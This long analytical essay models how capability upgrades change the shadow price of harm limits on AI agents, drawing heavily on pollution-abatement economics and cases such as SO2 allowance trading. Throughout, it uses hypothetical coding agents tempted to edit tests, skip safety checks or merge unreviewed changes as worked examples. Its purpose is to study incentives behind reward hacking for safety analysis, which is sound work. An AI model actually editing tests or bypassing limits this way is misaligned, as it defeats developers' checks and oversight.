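The rule for a single new option can fail if the agent faces a second limit. Suppose an agent can either idle or do job A. Idling does no harm, uses no compute and earns nothing, while job A does 2 units of harm, uses 2 units of compute and earns 2. The agent's expected harm may not exceed 1 and its expected compute may not exceed 0.5. The compute limit lets it do job A only a quarter of the time, which on average earns 0.5 and does 0.5 units of harm. That is only half the harm allowed, so the shadow price of harm is zero. The shadow price of compute is 1.

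Now the agent gains job N, which does 0.9 units of harm, uses no compute and earns 0.5. Job N is within both limits, so the rule implies that the price of harm can't rise. But the agent can now use its leftover harm allowance. It still does job A a quarter of the time, does job N about 56% of the time, and idles for the rest. Its earnings rise to about 0.78, and both limits now bind. Another unit of harm allowance would be worth 0.5/0.9, so the price of harm rises from 0 to about 0.56, while the price of compute falls from 1 to about 0.44.

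The proof fails because the best way to use job N is to combine it with job A, and the combination does more harm than job N alone. With compute held at 0.5, the agent earns the most by doing job A a quarter of the time and job N the rest. This earns 0.875 and does 1.175 units of harm, over the limit of 1. Gaining job N therefore has the same effect on the price of harm as gaining an over-limit option. The test based on D still works if the compute limit is held fixed. D is zero up to a harm limit of 0.5 and then rises until 1.175, so adding job N raises the price of harm at a limit of 1.

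A new option can also move two positive prices in opposite directions. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (van Baal, Morton and Severens, 2018) describes a health authority that has $2 million for operations but can spend only $1 million of it on staff, because doctors are scarce. A traditional operation costs $10,000, including $8,000 for staff. An operation with a surgical robot costs $20,000, including $5,000 for staff. Each yields 1 QALY, and the best mix yields about 145. Raising the total budget by $1,000 would add about 0.027 QALYs, and raising the staff limit by $1,000 within the same budget would add about 0.091.

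A newer robot then becomes available that partly automates the surgery. It costs $25,000 per operation, of which only $1,000 is for staff. Van Baal and colleagues calculate that, at the current shadow prices, each operation yields one QALY and displaces 17/22 of a QALY elsewhere, so the robot is worth buying. This is Brooks and Geoffrion's test with two shadow prices instead of one. Solving the problem again with the new robot raises the shadow price of money to about 0.037 QALYs per $1,000 and lowers the shadow price of staff spending to about 0.079. The new robot uses a lot of money and very little staff time, so money becomes scarcer relative to staff.

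An AI agent may well have separate limits on harm, compute and time. The one-option rule still applies to its harm limit if none of the other limits binds before or after the upgrade. In the example with jobs A and N, the compute limit was binding from the start.

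## How different kinds of capability gain change the shadow price

Most upgrades change many options at once. A faster model or a better debugger affects nearly everything the agent can do, so analyzing each option separately would take too long. It is easier to write the value function as V(b, t), where t is the level of some capability, and work out how its slope in b changes as t rises.

### The general condition

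V has increasing differences if the gain from loosening the limit, V(b″, t) − V(b′, t), grows with capability t whenever b″ > b′. The shadow price then rises with t or stays the same. If the gain shrinks with t, V has decreasing differences, and the price falls or stays the same. For two given levels of t, checking which case holds is the D(b) test from the previous section. Where V is smooth, the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂b∂t gives the rate at which the price changes with t.

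To find how a capability changes the shadow price, we can ask how a looser limit changes the value of the capability, because a cross-derivative is the same in either order. This second question is often easier. If a capability affects performance but not harm, then by the envelope theorem a little more of it is worth exactly what it adds to the agent's current best plan. The capability therefore raises the shadow price if a looser limit would move the agent towards plans that the capability improves more. The debugger lowered the shadow price of the rule against editing tests because it improved only honest runs, and a looser limit means fewer of those.

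The textbook envelope theorem assumes that the agent chooses numbers it can vary smoothly, but a coding agent usually chooses from a list of plans. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the formula holds for any set of options, wherever the value function V has a slope. Suppose plan x is best at capability t. If t changes slightly, the agent can still use x, so V can't fall below x's performance. The two are equal at t, so the curve for V touches the curve for x from above, and if both have slopes there, the slopes must match.

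When the capability also changes harm, its marginal value is the derivative of the Lagrangian instead of the derivative of performance. *Envelope Theorem* (Wainwright, 2004) derives this result for smooth problems. In the notation used here, it is ∂V/∂t = ∂r/∂t − λ ∂h/∂t, so each unit of harm avoided is worth λ.

Donald Topkis proved in 1978 that V can inherit increasing differences from performance, even without smoothness or concavity. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a number x, the harm is also x, and the extra performance from a higher x grows with t. Suppose the limit rises from b′ to b″ for both a weak and a strong agent. Let w be the weak agent's best choice under b″, and s the strong agent's best choice under b′.

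- If w is no higher than b′, the weak agent gains nothing from the looser limit, so the strong agent gains at least as much.
- If w is above b′, it is also above s. The weak agent could already have chosen s, so it gains at most what moving from s to w adds to its performance. The strong agent can now choose w, so it gains at least what the same move adds to its own performance, which is at least as much.

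This also holds when V is a staircase. The earlier staircase had steps for honest work, skipping the slow tests and editing the tests. Suppose an upgrade adds nothing to honest work, 5 points to skipping and 30 to editing. Raising the limit on each act from 3 to 5 then adds 55 points, up from 30 before the upgrade.

Topkis's theorem also covers agents that make several choices at once, but not usually when those choices share a limit. It requires that if two combinations of activities are within the limit, the combination with the higher amount of each activity is within it too. With a total limit of 1, the agent may do one unit of activity A or one unit of activity B, but not both. *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah, 2007) replaces this requirement with a form of concavity. If no activity makes another less productive at the margin, performance is concave,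 and total harm is the sum of each activity's harm, which rises at a steady or increasing rate, then loosening the limit leads the agent to do at least as much of every activity as before.

Under these conditions, a capability that adds a fixed amount to the value of each unit of one activity can't lower the shadow price. Suppose an agent merges x hundred unreviewed changes into one codebase and y hundred into another. Its performance is 4x − x² + 4y − y², and x + y can't exceed 1. The agent splits the allowance evenly, and the shadow price is 3. If a new capability makes each hundred changes to the first codebase worth 1 point more, the shadow price rises by only half a point, to 3.5, because the agent would use only half of any extra allowance on that codebase.

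*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an agent's best choices to rise with a parameter. The condition depends only on how the agent ranks its options, whereas a shadow price also depends on how much better one option is than another. Wainwright gives the example of a consumer whose utility is the product of the amounts of two goods. With a budget B and prices P and Q, the multiplier is B/(2PQ), so halving either price doubles it. If we measure utility by the logarithm of that product, the consumer buys the same goods, but the multiplier is 2/B, whatever the prices. A capability gain can therefore raise the shadow price on one scale and leave it unchanged on another. This ambiguity is smaller for an agent that chooses between gambles, because those choices determine its performance scale except for the zero point and the size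 of the unit.

Upgrades usually arrive as whole new versions, so we may care only about the difference between the old version and the new one. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that comparing the best choices under two regimes requires weaker assumptions than showing that choices rise all the way from one to the other. In one of their examples, a polluting firm produces more and does more research under a research subsidy than under an emissions tax. They prove this by comparing each policy with no policy. Similarly, a shadow price can rise and then fall between two versions and still end up higher than it began.

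### Gains in performance

A bonus leaves the shadow price unchanged only if it is the same for every option, such as 5 points for clearer reports whatever else the agent does. If only honest work earned the 5 points, switching to a forbidden shortcut would gain the agent 5 points less.

If an upgrade instead multiplies the performance of every option by k and leaves harm unchanged, the shadow price goes from λ to kλ. A tester changing the performance scale has the same effect on the shadow price, but with an upgrade the agent really does gain more from a looser limit. For the agent that merges unreviewed changes, with performance 4x − x², doubling the value of every merge raises the shadow price at b = 1 from 2 to 4.

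Doing twice as much work is different, because more work usually means more harm. Suppose k copies of an agent share one limit b, and one operator directs them all to maximise their total score. If V is concave, the operator does best by giving each copy b/k, for a total score of kV(b/k). The price is the slope of this total with respect to b, which is V′(b/k). Each copy has a tighter limit than a single agent would, so the price rises or stays the same. At b = 1, two copies of the merging agent have a price of 3, compared with 2 for one copy. If the limit had also doubled to 2, the price would have stayed at 2.

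### Less harm per unit of work

Other upgrades let the agent do the same work with less harm. Let F(z) be the performance from z units of work, and suppose each unit of work does 1/k units of harm. A limit of b then allows kb units of work, so

V(b) = F(kb) and λ = kF′(kb).

A higher k has two opposing effects on the price. Each unit of harm allowance pays for more work, but the agent is already doing more work, so the next unit of work may be worth less. Writing z for kb, the price changes with k at the rate

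F′(z) + zF″(z) = F′(z) · (1 − ρ), where ρ = −zF″(z)/F′(z).

The relative curvature of F, ρ, is roughly the percentage by which the value of the next unit of work falls when total work rises by 1%. The shadow price falls with k when ρ is above 1. It rises with k when ρ is below 1, which means each 1% increase in work adds more performance than the last one did.

Quah uses the same condition to explain how a consumer responds to a cheaper good. The consumer's dollars correspond to an agent's harm allowance. When the price falls, each dollar buys more of the good, but the consumer also needs fewer dollars to get enough. If the relative curvature of the utility from that good is at most 1, the consumer spends at least as much on it as before.

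Three functions with different curvature show all the possible directions at b = 1:

| Work per unit of harm, k | Price if F(z) = √z | Price if F(z) = ln z | Price if F(z) = 1 − e^(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.07 |

The square root has a relative curvature of 1/2 everywhere, so the shadow price always rises. The logarithm has a relative curvature of exactly 1, so the two effects cancel and the price stays the same. For 1 − e^(−z), the relative curvature is z, so the price rises until the agent is doing one unit of work and then falls.

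The function 1 − e^(−z) is a natural choice for a task the agent only has to solve once. Suppose an agent runs risky experiments on a live server to find the cause of a fault, and each unit of work finds the cause once on average. If discoveries occur at random, the chance that z units of work find it at least once is 1 − e^(−z). Better tools make each experiment less disruptive, so the agent can run more of them within the same allowance. At first this makes extra allowance more valuable. As the tools keep improving, the agent will probably find the cause without extra allowance, so adding more is worth little.

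The price peaks at kb = 1, so a tighter limit moves the peak to a higher k. Raising k from 2 to 4 lowers the price from 0.27 to 0.07 when b = 1, but raises it from 1.21 to 1.47 when b = 0.25. Under a complete ban, the price is kF′(0), so cleaner tools always raise the price if F′(0) is finite and positive.

For the agent that merges unreviewed changes, an automatic checker that halved the harm of each merge would reduce the shadow price to zero. The agent could then merge 200 changes within a harm limit of 1, which is as many as it would merge with no limit.

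Quah also considers a firm whose technology improves. Under certain conditions on its production function, the firm will produce more, but it may use more or less of its inputs. Similarly, an agent that pays a fixed charge for harm, with no ceiling, may do more or less harm as it becomes more capable. With F(z) = 1 − e^(−z) and a charge of 0.37 per unit, it does 1 unit of work and 1 unit of harm when k = 1. When k = 2, it does about 1.69 units of work but only 0.85 units of harm. Because it chooses less harm at the same charge, its shadow price at the old limit must have fallen.

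### More of another scarce resource

An agent may also be short of compute, time or human help. Let c be the amount of one such resource. Whether increasing c raises or lowers the shadow price of harm depends on whether the agent uses the resource together with harm or in place of it.

Suppose an agent has a harm allowance b and compute c, and each unit of performance uses one unit of both. Its maximum performance is then V = min(b, c). When c is below b, the agent runs out of compute before it reaches the harm limit, so the limit's shadow price is 0. When c is above b, only the harm limit restricts performance, and its shadow price is 1. More compute can therefore make a harm limit start to restrict performance, even if the agent gains no new kind of harmful act. At c = b, V has a corner, so loosening the harm limit gains nothing, while tightening it loses one unit of performance per unit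 of allowance.

The change is more gradual when tasks differ. Suppose the harm limit b applies to each task separately, and the amount of work the agent has enough compute to do, c, varies between tasks. The average price is then the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the harm limit before it runs out of compute. If c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the average price at b = 1 is 0.5. Doubling the compute for every task raises it to 0.75.

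Suppose that c is the number of changes human reviewers have time to check and b is the number of unreviewed changes the agent may merge, both in hundreds. If reviewed and unreviewed changes are equally useful, performance might be √(b + c), which makes the price of harm 1/(2√(b + c)). At b = 1, the price falls from 0.5 with no reviewers to 0.25 when they can check 300 changes. It falls because reviewed changes can replace unreviewed ones and each further change adds less to performance. If performance were b + c, each change would add the same amount, and more reviewers would leave the price at 1.

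### Tasks with a top score

Many tasks have a highest possible score R, such as passing every test. If the agent may use lotteries, the cap on the price from the previous section applies, with harmless work as the option below the limit. For any b above 0, this gives

λ(b) ≤ (V(b) − V(0))/b ≤ (R − V(0))/b.

V(0) is the best score the agent can reach without any measured harm. As V(0) approaches the top score R, the upper bound on the shadow price falls towards zero, however many forbidden shortcuts the agent has learned. With R = 1 and a harm limit of b = 0.1, the shadow price can't exceed 4 if V(0) is 0.6, 0.2 if V(0) is 0.98, or 0.01 if V(0) is 0.999.

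The shadow price can still rise as the agent improves. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 without harm and has no better option, so the shadow price is zero. An upgrade raises its harmless score to 0.9 and also gives it a shortcut that always scores 1 but does 0.2 units of harm. The bound at b = 0.1 falls from 4 to 1, but the actual price rises from 0 to 0.5.

The bound on the slope doesn't cover complete bans, where b = 0, or limits on each act, where V can jump. In both cases, loosening the limit by any amount still raises V by at most R − V(0). If an agent passes 99.9% of tests honestly, permission to cheat can raise its pass rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however good it is at cheating.

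Open-ended goals have no upper limit R. An agent that maximises profit can always earn more, so a better harmless plan doesn't limit how much more a harmful one could earn. If the agent has only two plans, and profit rises from 60 to 600 for the harmless one and from 100 to 1,000 for the harmful one, the gap between them grows from 40 to 400. The shadow price then rises tenfold if the plans' harm stays the same. The first part of the bound, (V(b) − V(0))/b, still holds, but it limits the price only to the agent's average gain per unit of allowance, which can grow without limit.

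Some goals that seem capped are open-ended. A coding agent that gets a bonus for speed may gain from skipping safety checks even when it passes every test. Developers also tend to replace tests that have become too easy. A new set with the same top score might reduce the same agent's honest pass rate from 98% to 50%, which raises the bound 25-fold at the same limit.

### Freedom to adjust something that was fixed

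An upgrade may also let an agent adjust a setting that was previously fixed. Suppose the merging agent relies on a system for undoing bad changes, and the system works best when the agent merges y hundred changes. Performance is 4x − x² − (x − y)², where the last term is the penalty for a mismatch between x and y. For the old agent, y is fixed at 1, the best setting for a limit of b = 1. The new agent can choose y, so it always sets y = x and avoids the penalty.

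| Limit b | Price with y fixed at 1 | Price with y adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

At b = 1, the new freedom adds nothing because the setting was already right. Moving the limit either way makes the freedom valuable, so its value D falls as b approaches 1 from below and rises once b passes 1. By the D(b) test, the new agent therefore has a lower shadow price than the old one under slightly tighter limits, the same price at b = 1, and a higher price under slightly looser limits.

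Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar principle in chemistry. Paul Samuelson introduced it to economics to show that demand responds more to price in the long run than in the short run (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996, *The LeChatelier Principle*). For an agent, the equivalent of demand is the amount of harm it would choose at a given charge. When the charge rises from 2 to 3, the agent that can adjust y cuts its harm from 1 to 0.5, but the agent with y fixed cuts it only to 0.75.

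An agent with a partly adjustable setting falls in between. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) prove in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* that an agent responds no more when adjustment is costly than when it is free, provided that its choices complement each other and that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one. The cost can be fixed or grow with the size of the change. In the example, if changing y costs (y − 1)², the agent cuts its harm to about 0.67.

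The effect on the price near b = 1 depends on the old setting having been the best for that limit. If y had been stuck at 0, which suits a tighter limit, making it adjustable would have raised the price at b = 1 from 0 to 2. If y had been stuck at 2, which suits a looser limit, the price would have fallen from 4 to 2. A developer who tightens a limit on an agent already in use can therefore lower the price by letting the agent adapt to the new limit.

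This pattern may not hold far from the original limit. If a task has a top score, both agents may reach it once the limit is loose enough, and D then returns to zero. D must fall somewhere before that point, and where it falls, the agent with more freedom has the lower shadow price, even though the limit is looser than the original. The pattern holds at every limit if D is convex. Chavas's *A global analysis of constrained behavior* gives a more general condition for Lagrange multipliers. The condition requires neither smooth functions nor a unique best choice, and the paper applies it to any change that enlarges the set of feasible options, including technical progress.

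### Combined gains

A real upgrade often combines several of these gains. If it multiplies performance by a and work per unit of harm by k, the price becomes akF′(kb). For the agent searching for a server fault at b = 1, raising k from 1 to 2 lowers the price from 0.37 to 0.27. Finding the fault would have to become about 36% more valuable to return the price to 0.37.

| Kind of gain | Effect on the shadow price | Condition |
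|---|---|---|
| Same bonus for every option | None | The bonus doesn't depend on harm |
| All performance multiplied by k | Multiplied by k | Harm stays the same |
| k copies sharing one limit | Rises or stays the same | V is concave and one operator directs all the copies |
| Less harm per unit of work | Rises if ρ is below 1, falls if ρ is above 1 | ρ = −zF″(z)/F′(z) at z = kb |
| More of a resource that the agent uses together with harm | Rises from 0 to 1 in the example | V = min(b, c), and c passes b |
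| More of a resource that the agent uses in place of harm | Falls | V depends on b + c, with diminishing returns |
| Harmless work approaches the top score | Forced towards zero, though it may rise on the way | R is fixed, b is above 0 and the agent can use lotteries |
| Freedom to adjust a fixed setting | None at the limit the setting suited, lower just below it, higher just above it | V is smooth and the freedom has value at nearby limits |

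## What pollution limits show about technical progress

Economists have long studied how new technology changes marginal abatement cost, which is the profit a firm loses when a regulator tightens its emissions limit by one unit. This cost is a shadow price. *On the impact of technological change on plant-level and sectoral marginal abatement* (Murty and Nagpal, 2023) derives it as the Lagrange multiplier on the emissions limit. A firm that gains a technology has more options under the same limit, as an upgraded agent does.

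In this field, though, researchers usually assumed that technical progress must lower the price. *A Note the Cost of Pollution Abatement* (Bréchet and Jouvet, 2007) cites half a dozen papers that say or assume so. The assumption is natural if you picture a device that cleans exhaust gas, since a better device makes each tonne of pollution cheaper to remove.

In *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve*, Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008) suspect that the assumption of innovation lowering marginal abatement costs came from a false analogy with ordinary production. Higher productivity lowers the cost of making one more unit of a product at any level of output. But the cost of cutting emissions by a tonne includes the profit the firm would have earned by emitting it, and a more productive firm would have earned more.

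### A formula for the price of emissions

In the model that Amir and colleagues use, a firm makes one product from energy and capital, where capital stands for all its other inputs. The firm is too small to affect any market price, and its product sells for 1 per unit. Each unit of emissions comes with a units of energy. The shadow price of the firm's emissions cap is then

price = a × (marginal product of energy − energy price).

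One more unit of allowance lets the firm use *a* more units of energy. Each unit of energy adds its marginal product to revenue and its price to the energy bill. The envelope theorem lets us ignore any small change the firm makes to its capital. With no cap, the firm would add energy until its marginal product equalled its price, which would make the price of emissions zero.

Amir and colleagues work out what four kinds of innovation do to this price, assuming diminishing returns and a cap that binds.

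A firm that switches from coal to natural gas emits less per unit of energy, so a rises. Like the automatic checker that halved the harm of each unreviewed merge, the switch allows more activity per unit of allowance but shrinks the bracket in the formula, because the next unit of energy adds less output. The shadow price rises if the cap is close enough to zero and falls if the cap is close enough to what the firm would emit without one. In between, it can rise or fall, and the old and new price curves might cross several times.

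A general productivity gain, by contrast, gives the firm more output from any combination of capital and energy. By the envelope theorem, a 1% gain is worth 1% of the firm's current output, so it raises the shadow price exactly when a looser cap leads the firm to produce more. Amir and colleagues derive the same condition and point out that people who debate pollution policy mostly take it for granted, because they expect caps to reduce output. The condition fails only if capital replaces energy so readily that a firm produces more under a tighter cap. Even then, a large enough productivity gain raises the price.

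The assumption that the firm can't affect market prices matters here. *Does Technological Innovation Really Reduce Marginal Abatement Costs?* (Bauman, Lee and Seeley, 2008) also considers a monopolist, which has to lower its selling price to sell more. For such a firm, according to Amir and colleagues, a productivity gain can raise the price of emissions when the required cuts are small and lower it when they are large.

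The nearest counterpart for an AI agent is a stronger underlying model that does all work better, whether or not the constraints permit that work. If an upgrade multiplies the performance of every option by k, it also multiplies the shadow price by k, but few real upgrades improve every option in the same proportion.

An innovation may also improve only the firm's capital, so that one machine does the work of two. A 1% improvement is worth 1% of what the firm spends on capital, so it raises the shadow price if the firm would buy more capital under a looser cap. The firm would do so when capital and energy are complements. When they are substitutes, it would buy less, and the improvement lowers the shadow price. Better furnaces should therefore raise the price because furnaces need fuel, while better insulation should lower it because insulation replaces fuel. Amir and colleagues think complements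 are the more plausible case for most firms. For AI agents, neither case seems more natural. A faster deployment script makes permission to merge unreviewed changes more valuable, whereas a debugger makes permission to edit tests less valuable.

End-of-pipe innovation makes it cheaper to remove pollution after the firm has produced it, as when a scrubber takes sulphur dioxide out of a power station's flue gas. The shadow price here is the cost of removing one more unit, so cheaper removal lowers it at every cap. The firm also responds by producing more pollution before cleaning, which pushes the cost of the next unit back up, but Amir and colleagues prove that this never outweighs the saving. An AI developer might similarly add a system that finds an agent's bad merges and reverts them before anyone uses the code. This would count as end-of-pipe only if the limit applied to the harm remaining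 after the reverts, and it would not reduce irreversible harm, such as a leaked password.

The proof assumes that the innovation cuts the cost of every level of removal by the same proportion. Amir and colleagues quote a case where that isn't true. Wet scrubbers remove more than 95% of the sulphur dioxide, while dry scrubbers cost less but remove only 80–90%. Cheaper dry scrubbers lower the price when a plant has to remove 80–90%, but raise it when the plant has to remove more than 95%. This fits the rule for a single new option, because a plant with a dry scrubber still emits 10–20% of its sulphur dioxide, which makes the dry scrubber an over-limit option under a cap of 5%.

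Cleaner energy and end-of-pipe cleaning raise a firm's profit under a cap and leave its uncapped profit unchanged, so they reduce the total cost of the cap even where cleaner energy raises the shadow price. General productivity gains and better capital raise uncapped profit too. Where they raise the shadow price at every cap, they also raise the total cost of the cap, but the firm still adopts them if its profit rises by more than the cost of adoption. Most upgrades to AI agents probably resemble these gains in productivity and capital, since developers want agents that get more done whether or not there is a limit.

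### Halving the pollution from each unit of output

Bréchet and Jouvet give a simple example. A firm makes √x units of output from x units of input, and all prices are 1. Making y units therefore takes y² units of input and earns a profit of y − y². At first each unit of output causes one unit of pollution, so the profit at pollution P is P − P² and the shadow price is 1 − 2P. An innovation then halves the pollution per unit of output. The firm can now make 2P units of output at pollution P, so its profit becomes 2P − 4P² and the shadow price becomes 2 − 8P.

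The two lines cross at P = 1/6, where 1 − 2P = 2 − 8P. The innovation raises the price if the cap is below 1/6 and lowers it if the cap is above 1/6.

| | Cap of 0.1, before | Cap of 0.1, after | Cap of 0.2, before | Cap of 0.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit under the cap | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total cost of the cap | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shadow price | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

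Under both caps, the firm earns more than before and the cap costs it less. But the firm would now pay 50% more for a little extra allowance under the tighter cap, and a third less under the looser one.

Bréchet and Jouvet note that the areas under the two price lines are equal, which is why cleaner production can't lower the price at every cap. The area under each line is the difference between the firm's profit with no cap and its profit with a cap of zero. Cleaner production changes neither profit, since it doesn't affect a firm that is free to pollute or one that can't produce at all. But the cleaner firm reaches its uncapped profit at P = 1/4 instead of P = 1/2. Its price line covers the same area over half the width, so the price must be higher at some caps.

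The crossing also matters if the regulator charges for pollution instead of capping it. The cleaner firm pollutes more than the old one at any charge between 2/3, the price where the lines cross, and 2, where even the cleaner firm stops producing. At a charge of 0.8 per unit, for example, the old firm pollutes 0.1 and the cleaner one pollutes 0.15. If the regulator instead required every firm to cut its pollution by 10% from its own uncapped level, the cap would be 0.45 for the old firm and 0.225 for the cleaner one, and their shadow prices would be 0.1 and 0.2.

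A similar split appears in models of the whole economy. In *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025) study how technical progress changes the best carbon price. In their basic model, the marginal cost of cutting emissions is φμ/σ, where μ is the share of emissions the economy avoids, φ measures how fast costs rise with that share, and σ is emissions per unit of output before any cuts. Cheaper abatement technology lowers φ, which lowers the carbon price.

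With a lower σ, the economy needs to avoid a smaller share of its emissions to reach any given level, but each tonne avoided is a larger share of the total. Coppens and colleagues show that a small fall in σ lowers the price if emissions are above half their level without climate policy, and raises it if they are below half. For example, suppose φ is 100 and output and σ are both 1. If emissions have to be 0.8, reducing σ to 0.9 lowers the price from 20 to about 12. If emissions have to be 0.2, the same change raises it from 80 to about 86. For Bréchet and Jouvet's firm, the dividing line is also at half when improvements are small. It was lower in the earlier example, at a third of the firm's original uncapped pollution, because the improvement was so large.

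Climate policy aims to bring emissions close to zero, so it eventually reaches the range where a cleaner economy has a higher carbon price. Coppens and colleagues find that this kind of progress probably lowers the best carbon price early in the transition and certainly raises it in the long run.

### Coal plants in India

Murty and Nagpal estimated the shadow price of carbon dioxide for India's coal-fired power sector in 2010 and 2015, using data on 46 plants in each year. They used the best-performing plants to construct two frontiers. The first is the most electricity a plant can generate given its capacity, coal and availability, which is the share of capacity not lost to breakdowns and maintenance. The second is the least carbon dioxide it can emit for the heat content of the coal it burns. A linear programme then divided a cap on total emissions among the plants to generate as much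 electricity as possible. The sector's shadow price was the multiplier on that cap.

The price rose by 14.5%, from 914.2 to 1,046.6 kilowatt-hours per tonne. To explain the rise, Murty and Nagpal changed one factor at a time from its 2010 level to its 2015 level.

| What changed | Effect on the price (kWh per tonne) | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average availability fell from 86.5% to 78.2% | −52.8 | −40% |
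| Average capacity rose from 1,176 to 1,471 megawatts | +116.3 | +88% |
| The cap rose from 352 to 401 million tonnes | 0 | 0% |
| Technology: emissions from a given amount of heat | +66.0 | +50% |
| Technology: electricity from given inputs | +2.9 | +2% |

Technology therefore accounts for 52% of the rise, and capacity and availability together for 48%. Nearly all of the 52% comes from the emissions frontier, which got worse, so it is not the effect of technical progress. At 93% of the plants, the same heat now produced more carbon dioxide. The shadow price still rose because at about three-quarters of the plants a little more heat added less carbon dioxide than before, so an extra tonne of allowance let them burn more coal. The electricity frontier barely moved, so these data give little evidence of how better generating technology would affect the price.

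The figures for capacity and availability are more useful. Extra capacity alone raised the price by 13.5%, because a plant with more capacity gets more electricity from additional coal. Lower availability reduced the price by about 6%, because it limits the electricity a plant can get from that coal. Both results fit the case of a resource that an agent uses together with harm. The exact size of each effect could depend on the order in which Murty and Nagpal changed the factors. No plant paid this price, which they calculated for a cap equal to what the plants would have emitted if all of them had been on the frontier.

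### A permit price that cheap coal brought down

The United States has had a market price for emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Under a 1990 law, the government gave power plants a fixed number of allowances, each for one ton, which they could trade or save for later. The scheme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. If a plant can remove a ton for less than the price of an allowance, it gains by removing the ton and selling the allowance, so the market price should settle near the marginal abatement cost.

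Sulfur dioxide allowance prices turned out far lower than forecasters expected. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) compares them with a detailed industry forecast from 1993, which predicted $273 per ton in 1995 dollars. The average in 1995–96 was $105, and early in 1996 the price dipped just below $70.

The forecast had mainly missed a new option for power plants in the Midwest, low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. The government had deregulated the railways in 1976 and 1980, for reasons unrelated to pollution. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that the cost of carrying this coal to the Midwest then fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to it simply because it was cheaper. From 1985 to 1993, emissions fell by almost 20% at the units that the scheme would cover first, though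 these units burned as much fuel as before.

When Montero and Ellerman added the missing factors to a model of the market, the predicted price fell from $273 to $106. They attribute 60% of that drop, or about $100, to the unexpected spread of western coal. Another 27% came from investments that firms couldn't reverse. Some firms had built scrubbers because they expected allowances to be expensive, and once built, the scrubbers were worth running even when the allowance price was low. The remaining 13% came from plants that joined the scheme voluntarily and from heavier use of the plants with scrubbers.

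This is close to the comparison we would want for an AI agent, because the cap was almost fixed and the price was calculated with and without the new option. Cheap low-sulphur coal let many plants meet their limits without a scrubber, so a little extra allowance saved them less. Fuel switching is also the standard example of cleaner energy in Amir and colleagues' model, where it lowers the price only if the cap is loose enough. The early sulphur limits were evidently loose enough, but under a much stricter limit the new option might have raised the price.

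Hitaj and Stocking (2014), in *Market Efficiency and the U.S. Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances*, find that allowance prices did not reflect marginal abatement costs in the first several years of trading. The near-perfect match between $106 and $105 may therefore be partly luck. The change in the modelled price is better evidence than the market price of cheap coal's effect on the shadow price.

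The reverse happened in 2005, when track failures disrupted deliveries of western coal. The price of low-sulphur coal in the Midwest tripled within a year, and some companies went back to high-sulphur coal and needed more allowances. Allowance prices rose above $1,200. We would expect a rise when firms lose an option that keeps them within the limit, but Schmalensee and Stavins attribute this one mainly to a new federal rule that would have effectively cut the cap by two-thirds. The coal shortage's share of the rise is unknown.

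### How large are the effects that raise the price?

In a footnote, Amir and colleagues mention evidence that could limit the importance of their results. According to this evidence, 98% of the reductions in nitrogen oxide emissions came from firms emitting less per unit of output, and 2% came from lower output. If firms kept their output fixed, innovation would generally lower the price, as the older literature assumed. Belloc and Bimonte (2025), in *Environmental regulation and pollution abatement under incremental innovation*, cite newer studies in which most of the reduction in emissions under carbon pricing also comes from lower emissions per unit of output.

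General productivity gains and better capital raise the shadow price of a pollution cap because the cap stops the firm from using its better technology to produce more. But the firm's ability to remove pollution is a good reason not to expect a large rise. A firm that can remove any amount of pollution for $100 a tonne will never pay more than $100 for another tonne of allowance, however productive it becomes. If removal gets more expensive as the firm does more of it, a more productive firm with more to clean up will still have a higher price, though the rise may be small.

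Cheaper dry scrubbers raise the shadow price under the strictest caps even if output stays the same, so the objection doesn't show that innovation always lowers it. The 98% figure also covers only one pollutant and describes where past reductions came from. The next reduction may come from a different source, because a firm that has already used its cheap ways of cleaning up may have to cut output.

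Belloc and Bimonte argue that firms will rely less and less on cutting output. Each step towards cleaner technology reduces the pollution from each unit of output, so the firm has to give up more output to avoid another tonne, and further innovation becomes the cheaper choice. They tested this on about 11,500 yearly observations of firms in the European carbon market from 2005 to 2019, using employees per tonne of emissions as a rough measure of clean technology. Higher permit prices were followed by cleaner production, and more so at firms that were already cleaner. They don't claim their estimates show causation.

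The same objection applies to AI agents, but how strongly it applies depends on how an agent complies with its limit. If a coding agent can fix almost any bug honestly by spending another hour on it, permission to edit a test is worth about an hour of work. To a more capable agent, it may be worth only a few minutes. If the limit rules out the only way the agent knows to finish a task, permission is worth as much as the finished task.

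### Where firms stop resembling agents

The firms in these models pay for their energy, so even without a cap they would stop at some level of emissions. This is why cleaner energy lowers the shadow price under loose caps. An agent that pays nothing for its inputs and always gains from doing more may have no such stopping point. In one of Murty and Nagpal's examples, plants maximise electricity and ignore the cost of fuel, and an innovation that reduces emissions per unit of fuel raises the shadow price at every cap. The same formula implies that dirtier technology lowers the shadow price, so a fall can also mean that a plant's technology has got worse.

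In these economic models, innovation improves a smooth production process, and each unit of pollution counts the same. A new AI model may be able to do something its predecessor couldn't do at all, such as find a security flaw, and its rules often forbid individual acts rather than limit a total. The scrubber example is a better guide to such cases than the formula because it compares separate options.

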